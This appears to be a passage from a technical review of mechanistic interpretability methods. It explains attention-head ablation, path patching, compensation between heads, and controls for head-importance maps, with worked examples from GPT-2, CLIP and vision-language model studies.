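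The figures may also be weak evidence about the heads themselves. Nearly every pair of heads in BERT's first layer scores 6.215, which is the natural logarithm of 500, the number of texts in the sample. Any two heads get exactly this score if each produces a different pattern for every text, even if the heads are unrelated.

### Path patching

A positive interaction doesn't prove that one head feeds the other. Two heads in the same layer can have a positive interaction because a later head needs both. Path patching tests a single link by changing only what one head receives from another. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2023) used it in *Interpretability in the Wild*, a study of how the language model GPT-2 chooses between two names. For the link from A1 to A2, it works as follows:

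1. Run the intact model on the cat photograph and store the output of every head.
2. Run the model again with A1's output replaced by a neutral value, but hold every other head at its stored output. Record the input that A2 would now receive.
3. Run the model a third time with A1 restored. Compute A2's output from the recorded input, and recompute everything after A2.
4. Compare the margin with that of the intact run.

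In the third run, A2 contributes 0.7 instead of 2.0, while A1's own 0.5 remains in the residual stream. The margin is 0.7, so the link from A1 to A2 contributes 1.3. Replacing A1's output while holding all later components at their stored outputs gives a margin of 1.5, so the direct link from A1 to the classifier contributes 0.5. Together, the two links account for the total effect of 1.8. In a deeper network, the contributions of the links rarely sum exactly to the total effect, because a signal can pass through several heads in a row and later steps are nonlinear.

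The second run must hold the other heads fixed, because otherwise the change in A1 could reach A2 through heads in between, and the experiment would no longer isolate the link. The original version lets the feedforward blocks respond, so the links it measures include routes through them. Freezing these blocks too gives a stricter test.

One can split a link further into its effects on A2's queries, keys and values. Replacing only A2's queries in the third run shows how much of the 1.3 comes from a change in the CLS query. In the name-choice study, one group of heads works mainly by changing the queries of another group in later layers.

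The result depends on the replacement, as it does when masking a whole head. Wang, Variengien and colleagues used replacements from similar sentences with unrelated names, so the links they found carry information about which name is which.

The number of runs needed grows quickly with the size of the model. ViT-Base has 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers. One run of the second kind covers all receivers of a given head, but each pair needs its own run of the third kind, so testing every pair takes more than 60 times as many runs per image as removing each head once. Researchers therefore usually start from the output and trace backwards, following only the strongest links.

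### Compensation for a missing head

Path patching also showed that GPT-2 can replace missing heads. The prompts in the name-choice task resemble "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues had found three heads that copy the right name to the output, which they called name movers. When they removed all three, the margin between the two names fell by only 5 per cent, because other heads, which had contributed little before, copied the name instead. These heads behaved like Q in the table above.

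Subtracting a head's total effect from its direct contribution gives a simple measure of compensation. The result is 1 for M and 0 for A2, which has no later head to respond to its removal. It is −1.3 for A1, because removing A1 also weakens a later head.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found compensation between whole attention layers in a language model with 7 billion parameters, using factual prompts. When they replaced one attention layer's output with its output on another prompt, a later attention layer often contributed more to the right answer. Late feedforward blocks, which normally lower the logit of the leading answer, lowered it less after the replacement. The attention layer's response resembles Q, and the feedforward blocks' response resembles N. The model was trained without dropout, a technique that switches off random units during training, so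 learning to cope with missing units can't explain the effect.

Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated single heads on ordinary text in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*. Models of several families and sizes compensated for the missing head, but the compensation was incomplete on average and varied widely from prompt to prompt. In some cases, later components overcorrected and the right answer's logit ended up higher than before the ablation.

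They traced part of the effect to the final normalisation, which could restore up to about 30 per cent of a head's direct contribution. Suppose a head adds 1.5 to a margin of 4.0, and removing it also lowers the normalisation's divisor by 10 per cent. The remaining 2.5 becomes 2.5 / 0.9 = 2.78, so the margin falls by 1.22 instead of 1.5, even though no other component has changed its output. If the remaining margin were negative, the smaller divisor would make it more negative, and the margin would fall by more than 1.5.

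Another part came from small groups of feedforward neurons that normally lower the right answer's logit but lower it less when the head is missing. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure. It differs from a backup because the neurons are already active when the head is present.

Attention heads can also compensate when other heads are removed. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studied a GPT-2 head that lowers a word's logit if the word appears in the prompt and earlier components already favour it. Removing the name movers leaves less for this head to suppress. The researchers attributed 39 per cent of the compensation in the name-choice task to this mechanism.

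If a backup head takes over after a head is removed, the model can manage without the removed head. If an opposing head's output drops or the divisor shrinks, the removed head did contribute to the prediction, and the measured effect understates how much. A small total effect is consistent with either explanation. These measurements all come from language models. In image classifiers, the layer 1 head whose removal barely changed Li and colleagues' predictions may be an example of such compensation, but this is untested.

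### Pairs of heads in GPT-2's name-choice task

Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, measured interactions between heads on the name-choice task. In the chain of roles that Wang, Variengien and colleagues had identified, duplicate-token heads and induction heads detect that "John" has occurred twice, and previous-token heads supply the induction heads with information about neighbouring words. S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) then steer the name movers away from "John", so they copy "Mary".

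Aghilar and colleagues chose ten heads that covered these five roles and tested all 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of active and masked heads. They replaced each masked head's output with its mean over 30 sentences with unrelated names. They scored each combination by subtracting the wrong name's logit from the right name's and averaging the result over 30 prompts, and they repeated the experiment with five samples of prompts.

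For each head, they computed how much switching it on raised the margin in each of the 512 combinations of the other nine. The table shows this gain for six heads when the other nine are masked, in the combination where the gain is smallest, and in the one where it is largest. The first number in each head's name is its layer, counting from 0.

| Head | Role | Gain with the other nine masked | Smallest gain | Largest gain |
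|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.11 | Previous token | −0.02 | −0.04 | 0.44 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.37 | 0.22 | 1.51 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | 0.47 | 0.32 | 1.82 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 0.15 | −1.21 | 0.19 |
| 9.9 | Name mover | −0.05 | −0.27 | 0.53 |
| 10.0 | Name mover | −0.24 | −0.25 | 0.78 |

Heads 4.11, 9.9 and 10.0 contribute nothing or do slight harm on their own, but help when combined with certain other heads. This makes sense for the name movers, because they receive little information about which name to copy without the S-inhibition heads.

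Aghilar and colleagues go too far in calling these heads "invisible to activation patching", meaning tests that change one head at a time. Their test restores one head while the other nine are masked. The usual test removes one head and leaves the others active. It could well detect a name mover, because the heads that feed it are still active. The 1,024 combinations include this case, but the published tables don't report it separately.

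The paper splits each head's largest gain into three parts. The unique part is the smallest gain, the redundant part is the gain with all other heads masked minus the smallest gain, and the rest is synergy. This works well for the pair P and Q, where P gains 2 when Q is masked and 0 when Q is active, so its redundancy is 2. A1 gains 0.5 when A2 is masked and 1.8 when A2 is active, so its synergy is 1.3.

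But N adds 0 without M and −1 with it, so its redundancy is 1 even though it replaces nothing. Similarly, head 9.6 has a redundancy of 1.37 almost entirely because it lowers the margin by 1.21 in its worst combination. The paper connects this to the known backup heads, but a head that harms the prediction when others are present counteracts them more than it backs them up.

For pairs, Aghilar and colleagues use the interaction with its usual sign, so that a positive value means synergy. They compute it for each of the 256 combinations of the other eight heads, then report the largest positive and the largest negative value. A pair can therefore score on both. They also extended the analysis to all 26 heads of the known network. These are the averages for four kinds of pair, with the size of the negative interaction written as a positive number:

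| Kind of pair | Positive, 10 heads | Negative, 10 heads | Positive, 26 heads | Negative, 26 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction and S-inhibition | 0.383 | 0.003 | 0.475 | 0.045 |
| Duplicate-token and induction | 0.000 | 0.226 | 0.198 | 0.244 |
| Two name movers | 0.272 | 0.165 | 0.203 | 0.236 |
| Two S-inhibition heads | 0.200 | 0.039 | 0.148 | 0.158 |

The first two rows fit the chain. S-inhibition heads depend on what induction heads supply, as A2 depends on A1. Duplicate-token and induction heads both detect the repeated name, so each can partly replace the other. But that result comes from a single pair in the ten-head study, and it is much less clear among the twelve pairs in the larger study.

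The paper's text also states that heads with the same role are mainly redundant. The ten-head figures contradict this, since both kinds of same-role pair have larger positive values than negative ones. With 26 heads, the negative values are slightly larger, but hardly enough to call same-role heads mainly redundant.

The largest of 256 values tends to be high partly by chance, and it may come from a combination in which most of the network is missing. An average over combinations would better show how the heads normally work together. With 26 heads, there are about 67 million combinations, so a study normally has to sample them and can miss the true extremes.

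The larger study also shows how much a head's apparent role depends on which other heads are active. With the other 25 heads masked, switching on head 8.6 raises the margin by only 0.02, compared with 0.47 when nine were masked. Head 10.7, which *Copy Suppression* examined, raises the margin by 1.05 when the other 25 are masked but lowers it by 2.02 in its worst combination. This would be expected if the head suppresses whichever name the rest of the model favours, because it would then help when the model favours "John" and hurt when it favours "Mary".

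For pairs of such a suppressing head and an S-inhibition head, the positive value minus the negative one is strongly negative on average (−0.877), and Aghilar and colleagues classify these pairs as redundant. But S-inhibition heads help the model choose "Mary" while the suppressing heads work against that choice, so the pairs resemble M and N rather than P and Q.

### A classifier whose layers follow a known formula

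In most models, researchers have to infer these relations from masking. In *Symmetry Reveals Layerwise Dynamics*, Lutz, Haris and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers that were simple enough for them to write down approximately what each layer does to the class signal. The models have one attention head per layer and no feedforward blocks or normalisation. Each input contains labelled examples and one test example, and the model has to infer the classes from the examples alone. The data are synthetic, and the main experiments used 64 examples with seven features and three classes.

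Every token holds a feature vector x and a label vector y. For a labelled example, y starts with a 1 for its class and 0 elsewhere. For the test example, y starts as all zeros, and its final value gives the class logits. So y gives a readable class signal in every layer without a probe.

The trained weights showed little structure. The task doesn't depend on the order of the features or the names of the classes, but training can still produce weights that do. Lutz and colleagues therefore trained a second version in which every layer randomly shuffled the features and classes, applied attention, and undid the shuffle. Each of its weight matrices had a pattern that two numbers could describe. After averaging over five training runs, the two versions assigned nearly the same probabilities to the correct class (R² above 0.98, where 1 means perfect agreement).

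With the simplified weights, each layer does the following:

A = softmax( α · X Xᵀ + γ · Y Yᵀ )

X ← X + α′ · A X

Y ← Y + γ′ · A Y

The rows of X and Y are the tokens' feature and label vectors. Attention uses the label vectors after subtracting the average over the classes from each. Tokens attend only to the examples, not to the test example. The first line gives a larger attention weight to examples with similar features (scaled by α) and similar labels (scaled by γ). The other two lines use the same weights to add a weighted average of the examples' features and labels to each token. This formula reproduced the outputs of the original, unconstrained model with an R² of about 0.9.

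For the test example, each layer therefore adds this amount to the margin of cat over dog:

added margin = γ′ · Σ (attention to example i) · (margin of example i)

This amount grows from layer to layer for two reasons. The examples attend mostly to others of their own class, which increases their margins. The test example picks up some of the cat signal, which makes it more similar to the cat examples and shifts its attention towards them.

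A small calculation shows both effects. It uses the constants from one of the paper's simulations (α = 1, γ = 5, α′ = 0.08, γ′ = 0.1), but only one feature and two classes of equal size. All cats start at +1, all dogs at −1, and the test example at +0.2.

| Layer | Attention on cat examples | Margin of each cat example before the layer | Added to the test example's margin | Test example's margin afterwards |
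|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 1.10 | 0.031 | 0.050 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 1.21 | 0.049 | 0.100 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 1.33 | 0.079 | 0.179 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 1.46 | 0.118 | 0.297 |

Layer 5 directly contributes six times as much as layer 1. But all five layers use the same constants, so skipping any one of them leaves the same four-layer model, with a margin of 0.179. Each layer therefore has a total effect of 0.118. Layer 1's direct contribution makes it look nearly irrelevant, even though removing it lowers the margin exactly as much as removing layer 5. Skipping any two layers leaves a margin of 0.100, which gives each pair an interaction of +0.039. In a trained model, the constants differ between layers, so the total effects would not be exactly equal.

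Lutz and colleagues prove that the margin eventually grows exponentially with depth if the classes start far enough apart and the test example starts sufficiently closer to the right one. This condition isn't necessary, since the example above doesn't meet it and its margin still grows in every layer. The same formula also amplifies errors. If the test example started at −0.2, the table would be a mirror image and the model would become steadily more confident in "dog". These layers strengthen whichever class the first layer favours, without checking whether it is correct.

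Unlabelled examples can also help only through later layers. Their label vectors start at zero, so they add nothing to the test example's class signal in layer 1. But in that layer they receive label information from similar examples, which they can pass to the test example in the next. In a version of the task with eight labelled examples, adding up to 120 unlabelled ones raised accuracy from about 75 to more than 80 per cent. Logistic regression didn't improve because it can't use unlabelled examples.

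## When a map of important heads explains a model

To use a head-by-class map as an explanation of a prediction, one needs an argument with four steps:

1. Masking the head lowers the cat score.
2. So the head matters for recognising cats.
3. So recognising cats is the head's function.
4. So a map of such heads explains why the model answers "cat".

Every step adds an assumption, and masking experiments mostly test the early ones.

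### What each step assumes

A map of important heads can be wrong because the code masks the wrong numbers. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, examined a natural way of coding the mask that makes this mistake. In ViT-Base, each head produces 64 numbers per token, and the output matrix then mixes the numbers from all 12 heads into one vector of 768. The faulty method sets the first 64 entries of that vector to zero, which removes part of every head's contribution instead of all of head 1's. In a language model with 144 heads, the faulty scores on a copying task had a correlation of 0.057 with the correct ones, and the two lists of the five most important heads had no head in common.

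Even with correct code, the cat score may fall only because masking gives later layers inputs unlike those they received in training. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) points out that the drop alone can't rule this out.

Inferring a head's function from its importance is probably the weakest step. Suppose a head detects fine texture, and removing it lowers the margin of every class by 1. If photographs of cats have an average margin of 0.8 and photographs of buses have one of 4, accuracy falls sharply for cats and hardly changes for buses. A map based on accuracy would make the head look specific to cats, although removing it lowers both margins equally. A map of margins avoids this mistake, but it can still suggest the wrong function. If removing the head instead lowers the cat margin by 2 and the bus margin by 0.2, the map correctly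 shows that cats depend on the head more, although the head still detects texture and would respond to a carpet too. Its output on images without cats would reveal this, but the map's cat column doesn't include those images.

A head can have several functions. Kadem and Zheng note that masking such a head shows that it is important but not which of its functions the task needed.

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes a causal-mechanistic explanation as covering the relevant components, how they are organised and how they interact to produce the behaviour. A map of single heads covers only the components, so it is not a full explanation of this kind. It may also miss most of the relevant components. Barez and colleagues warn that changing one component can have a large effect even if most of the mechanism lies elsewhere.

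### Five tests

Researchers can test parts of this argument:

| Test | Procedure | Explanation it helps to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Matched random heads | Mask random sets with the same number of heads in each layer | Any heads from those layers would do |
| Double dissociation | Find two sets of heads that each harm their own task and spare the other | One task is simply more fragile |
| Transfer | Mask the chosen heads on other data | The choice fits quirks of one dataset |
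| Sufficiency | Keep or restore only the chosen heads | Other heads do essential work |
| Prediction | Use the map to forecast the effect of new masks, then run them | The map only restates old measurements |

The number of random draws limits how strong the evidence from a random control can be. If the chosen heads beat all N random sets, the p-value is 1 / (N + 1), which is 0.09 for 10 sets, 0.05 for 20 and 0.001 for 1,000. Huang picked the five most important heads on one part of the data, tested them on the rest against 1,000 draws of random heads and 1,000 of layer-matched ones, and got p = 0.001. The effects of all 144 heads also had a rank correlation of 0.974 between the two parts, so the ranking depended little on the choice of examples. Random sets should also be searched as extensively as the chosen ones, but in the CLIP bias study they were not.

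*Translation Heads* (2026) gives an example of a double dissociation. It reports how a Gemma model with 12 billion parameters translated from English into French after 1 per cent of its heads were removed. Without the "language heads", the model mixed French with English or other languages. When the "translation heads" were removed instead, it kept writing French but left out part of the meaning. If the damage were general, and staying in French were the more fragile ability, removing the translation heads should have disrupted the French too. These are illustrative outputs, so they show the kind of failure better than its frequency.

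Two lists of heads can overlap and still fail a transfer test. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) looked for heads whose removal made a classifier judge a model's answers to be like the speech of people with aphasia, a language disorder. The sets found on two tasks, one about Cinderella and one about a sandwich, shared more heads than chance would predict. But removing only the shared heads never produced the intended impairment on either task. Removing both sets together produced it on both tasks for only one of nine pairs, and mostly turned the answers into scrambled text. A more powerful search is more likely to find a set that works only on the data used to find it, as *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes of methods that learn where a variable is located.

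### Matched heads and other datasets in Head Pursuit

In *Head Pursuit*, Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2025) scored heads by how well a list of words describes their outputs. For a concept such as countries, they took the vectors that the model uses to compute the logits of country names. An algorithm picks the vector that best matches a head's outputs over many inputs and fits it to them. It then repeats this on the part of the outputs still unexplained, typically 50 times. A head's score is the share of the variation in its outputs that the chosen vectors together explain.

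Basile and colleagues multiplied the outputs of the highest-scoring heads by −1, which changes each head's direct contribution by twice as much as zeroing it would. As a control, they did the same to ten random sets of the other heads, each with the same number of heads in each layer as the selected set.

The table shows results for LLaVA-NeXT-7B, a vision-language model that had to name the class of each image. Accuracy is expressed as a share of the intact model's accuracy, and the figures for random heads are medians.

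| Dataset | 8 selected | 8 random | 32 selected | 32 random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.69 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.99 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.17 | 1.02 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| RESISC45 (aerial images) | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.93 |
| DTD (textures) | 1.01 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.88 |

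With 32 heads, the selected sets lower accuracy far more than the typical random set on every dataset. The comparison with random heads matters more in other models. Inverting 32 random heads cut relative accuracy on traffic signs to 0.41 in Gemma3-12B and 0.38 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. A fall to 0.4 with the selected heads would therefore have been no evidence of specialisation, but inverting them cut relative accuracy to zero in both models.

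To test transfer, Basile and colleagues selected 16 heads on one dataset and inverted them on another. Datasets with similar content, such as the two digit datasets and the two sets of images taken from above, tended to share heads, and inverting heads selected on one harmed performance on the other. Inverting heads selected for digits also harmed traffic-sign recognition, and many traffic signs show numbers. This suggests that the shared heads carry a more general feature that traffic-sign recognition relies on, although they would have looked specific to traffic signs on a map that covered only that dataset.

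Basile and colleagues suggest that these heads help the model recognise numbers, but the heads could just help it write them. The method selects heads by their match with output words, and the model had to write the class name. One of the paper's captions fits the second explanation. When the researchers multiplied the outputs of 16 "quantity" heads by 5, "Two women walking dogs on leashes" became "Three people walking two dogs on leashes". The new caption has more number words but apparently no better count of the people. Asking the model to answer with letters that stand for digits would help to separate recognising a number from writing it.

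Basile and colleagues inverted heads of the language model Mistral-7B that matched country names. Inverting at least eight heads (0.8 per cent of the total) hurt performance on questions with a country as the answer, while performance on other questions declined more gradually. Inverting heads chosen by their average logit for country names hurt performance on both kinds of question equally. The first result is a single dissociation. A double dissociation would also require a second set of heads, perhaps for months, whose inversion hurts performance on questions about months but not on those about countries.

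### Naming an object and locating it

In *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*, Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026) compared the heads that two LLaVA-1.5 models and InternVL-3.5 8B use for naming an object with those they use for giving the coordinates of a box around it.

They took 50 photographs and made a copy of each in which an image-editing model had replaced an object with background. They then ran the model on the copy but gave one head the output it had produced on the original. Their score compares the perplexity P of the correct answer in three runs:

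mediation fraction = [ P(copy) − P(patched copy) ] / [ P(copy) − P(original) ]

If the perplexity is 10 on the copy, 2 on the original and 6 on the patched copy, the fraction is 0.5, so this head alone closes half of the gap. This tests whether the head is sufficient, because the rest of the network receives information about the object only through that head. The test is stricter than removing the head, which mainly tests whether it is necessary.

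Only a few heads had high scores, mostly in layers 11 to 16 in LLaVA and layers 16 to 22 in InternVL. The two tasks shared 20 of their top 50 heads in LLaVA-7B, 15 in LLaVA-13B and 18 in InternVL. Schaumlöffel and colleagues conclude that the tasks depend on largely distinct heads.

The two tasks' sets of 50 heads share 20, whereas two random sets of 50 from LLaVA-7B's 1,024 heads would share 2.4 on average. However, both tasks use the same layers, which would produce some overlap by itself. If both sets lay entirely in layers 11 to 16, which have 192 heads, they would share about 13 by chance. The overlap is therefore some evidence that the tasks share particular heads, but much weaker evidence than the comparison with the whole model suggests.

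Schaumlöffel and colleagues then zeroed growing numbers of heads and measured how well the models located objects. Localisation accuracy fell strongly when they removed the heads with the highest scores for either localisation or classification. Removing heads with scores near zero had little effect. The researchers infer that the model first identifies the object and then locates it.

This order is plausible, and their attention-knockout results support it, but the removals don't establish it. In LLaVA-7B, removing the top 50 classification heads also removes 20 of the top 50 localisation heads, which could account for much of the damage. Removing only the classification heads that are not among the top 50 localisation heads would test this. The control is also weak, because heads with scores near zero are by definition unlikely to matter, and many of them are outside the layers where both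 tasks take place.

The paper reports only localisation accuracy after these removals, so it's unclear whether the localisation heads matter for naming objects. If removing them didn't impair classification, that would be a single dissociation, consistent with the proposed order. If that order is right, localisation should fail whenever identification does, so a double dissociation would count against it. Failing to find a double dissociation can therefore be informative, because it may mean that one task depends on the other.

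Changing the input does affect the two tasks differently. When the researchers shuffled all the image tokens, LLaVA-7B's localisation accuracy fell from 35.3 to 1.9 per cent, while its classification accuracy rose from 58.1 to 62.4 per cent. The model evidently needs the layout to locate an object but not to name it. The experiment doesn't show which heads process the layout.

### CLIP heads that respond to writing

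*Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* combines several of the tests. For each head in the last fifth of CLIP's layers, the researchers trained a small network that rewrites the head's output as a sum of a few learned features. They then scored the heads in two ways:

- The clarity score is the average similarity between the images that most activate a feature. Features for objects respond to similar images. Features for writing respond to unrelated images that happen to contain text, so a low score suggests a head that processes writing.
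- The text attribution score uses images with an added strip of text and measures how strongly the patches in that strip support a feature.

The researchers muted the selected heads by setting their CLS → CLS weight to 1, which stopped them from carrying patch information into CLS. Muting the heads selected by clarity raised average accuracy across five CLIP models from 45.6 to 82.4 per cent on photographs of objects with misleading sticky notes. On ordinary images, average accuracy fell from 81.5 to 80.5 per cent, but the largest model lost 3.3 points.

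As a control, the researchers muted 20 random sets of the same size, drawn from the same late layers. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on images with misleading text that an image-editing model had added:

| CLIP model | Selected heads | Random heads, average | Random heads, best of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | +18.6 | −5.1 | +11.8 |
| ViT-L/14 | +14.6 | −0.8 | +11.7 |
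| ViT-H/14 | +23.3 | +7.9 | +16.5 |
| ViT-g/14 | +18.5 | +4.8 | +16.4 |
| ViT-bigG/14 | +12.8 | −3.7 | +12.6 |

The selected heads beat every random set in all five models, though by only 0.2 points in the largest model. Some random sets brought gains of more than 16 points, so a gain of that size would be poor evidence without the random sets for comparison. These sets were matched less closely than in *Head Pursuit*, because they didn't have the same number of heads in each layer as the selected set.

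The study also tested whether its head rankings predict the effects of muting heads. The researchers muted each head separately on images they had not used for scoring and compared the effects with the rankings. The clarity ranking had a rank correlation of 0.71 with these effects in ViT-B/16 and 0.40 in ViT-H/14. The clarity score involves no masking, so it does predict the effects, but only weakly in the larger model. A simpler gradient measure that needs no learned features did about as well, with correlations of 0.65 and 0.40.

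How the heads use writing is less clear. When the researchers replaced the words in the added strip with scrambled characters, the text attribution ranking stayed almost the same in ViT-B/16 (correlation of 0.98) and similar in ViT-H/14 (0.79). They conclude that the heads detect the form of writing rather than readable words. In ViT-B/16, even a blank strip predicted the effects of muting nearly as well as real words, so some of its "text" heads may respond to borders in general.

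But the ranking only measures whether a head's features respond to the strip, not whether they also distinguish one word from another. Another experiment in the paper suggests that many do. With 100 different words used across the images, 69 per cent of the text features in layer 11 of ViT-B/16 had the same word on at least half of their ten most activating images. The same heads could both detect script and distinguish words.

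The selection was stable when the researchers retrained the features on ViT-B/16 with other random seeds, unlike the head roles that Nam and colleagues found with learned gates. The method worked much less well on larger systems. The researchers repeated the procedure on the image encoders of three families of vision-language models and zeroed the selected heads. In Gemma-3 12B, this raised accuracy on the easiest set of attacked questions from 50.7 to 51.7 per cent, but zeroing one random set of heads from the same layers raised it to 51.8. Zeroing the selected heads gave better accuracy than zeroing the random set only on the hardest questions (46.9 against 46.0 per cent). In InternVL3.5 8B, zeroing the selected heads changed almost nothing. The researchers therefore don't claim that their selection beats random heads in these systems.

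### Is a map of important heads an explanation?

The case for importance maps is mainly practical. They are fairly easy to produce. The clarity ranking, for instance, needed no labels and was stable with 1,000 to 2,000 images. Experiments can prove them wrong, as the Gemma result shows. They can also guide useful changes to a model. Basile and colleagues reduced toxic outputs from Mistral-7B by 34 and 51 per cent on two sets of prompts by inverting 32 heads, while inverting random heads changed the number by +13 and −5 per cent. In the CLIP study, muting a head only when its output was unusually large cut the average accuracy loss on ordinary images from 1.0 to 0.2 points, though accuracy on the sticky-note images was then 76.8 per cent instead of 82.4.

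Someone who wants to protect CLIP from misleading labels needs to know which heads to mute, but not whether those heads recognise words or only letter shapes. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) describes a similar pragmatic approach, which aims for measurable results instead of an account of the model's internals. The paper also argues that a statement such as "this head mediates the behaviour" is a causal claim and needs evidence that can support one. A new classifier trained on a head's output, for example, can't provide that evidence.

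One objection to treating a map as an explanation is that it locates a computation without describing it. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, tests locating and describing separately. One track scores methods on finding the components that carry a behaviour from input to output. The other requires a hypothesis about what a model represents and where. Researchers build a simple causal model with a variable for the concept, change that variable in both the simple model and the network, and check whether the outputs change in the same way. To test the texture head, one could run the network on an image of a smooth animal and replace the head's output with its output for a furry one. If the head carries texture, the scores of all classes that depend on fur should rise, including classes not used to build the map.

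This objection seems right about step 4. A map with good controls shows which heads change this prediction when masked, but not what in the photograph made the model choose "cat". It also gives little basis for predicting how the model will classify an unusual cat.

Schaumlöffel and colleagues ranked heads, but they also copied random tokens from inside an object into the area around it, widening the object by one or two tokens on each side. The predicted boxes grew by about the same amount, even though the added tokens were in the wrong places. This suggests that the model draws the box around all the tokens that look like part of the object, however they are arranged. Unlike a list of heads in layers 11 to 16, this rule can be used to predict results on untested images. But the rule is incomplete. Shuffling the tokens within the object left LLaVA-7B's localisation accuracy at 35.3 per cent,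 consistent with the rule, but lowered InternVL's from 72.6 to 37.7.
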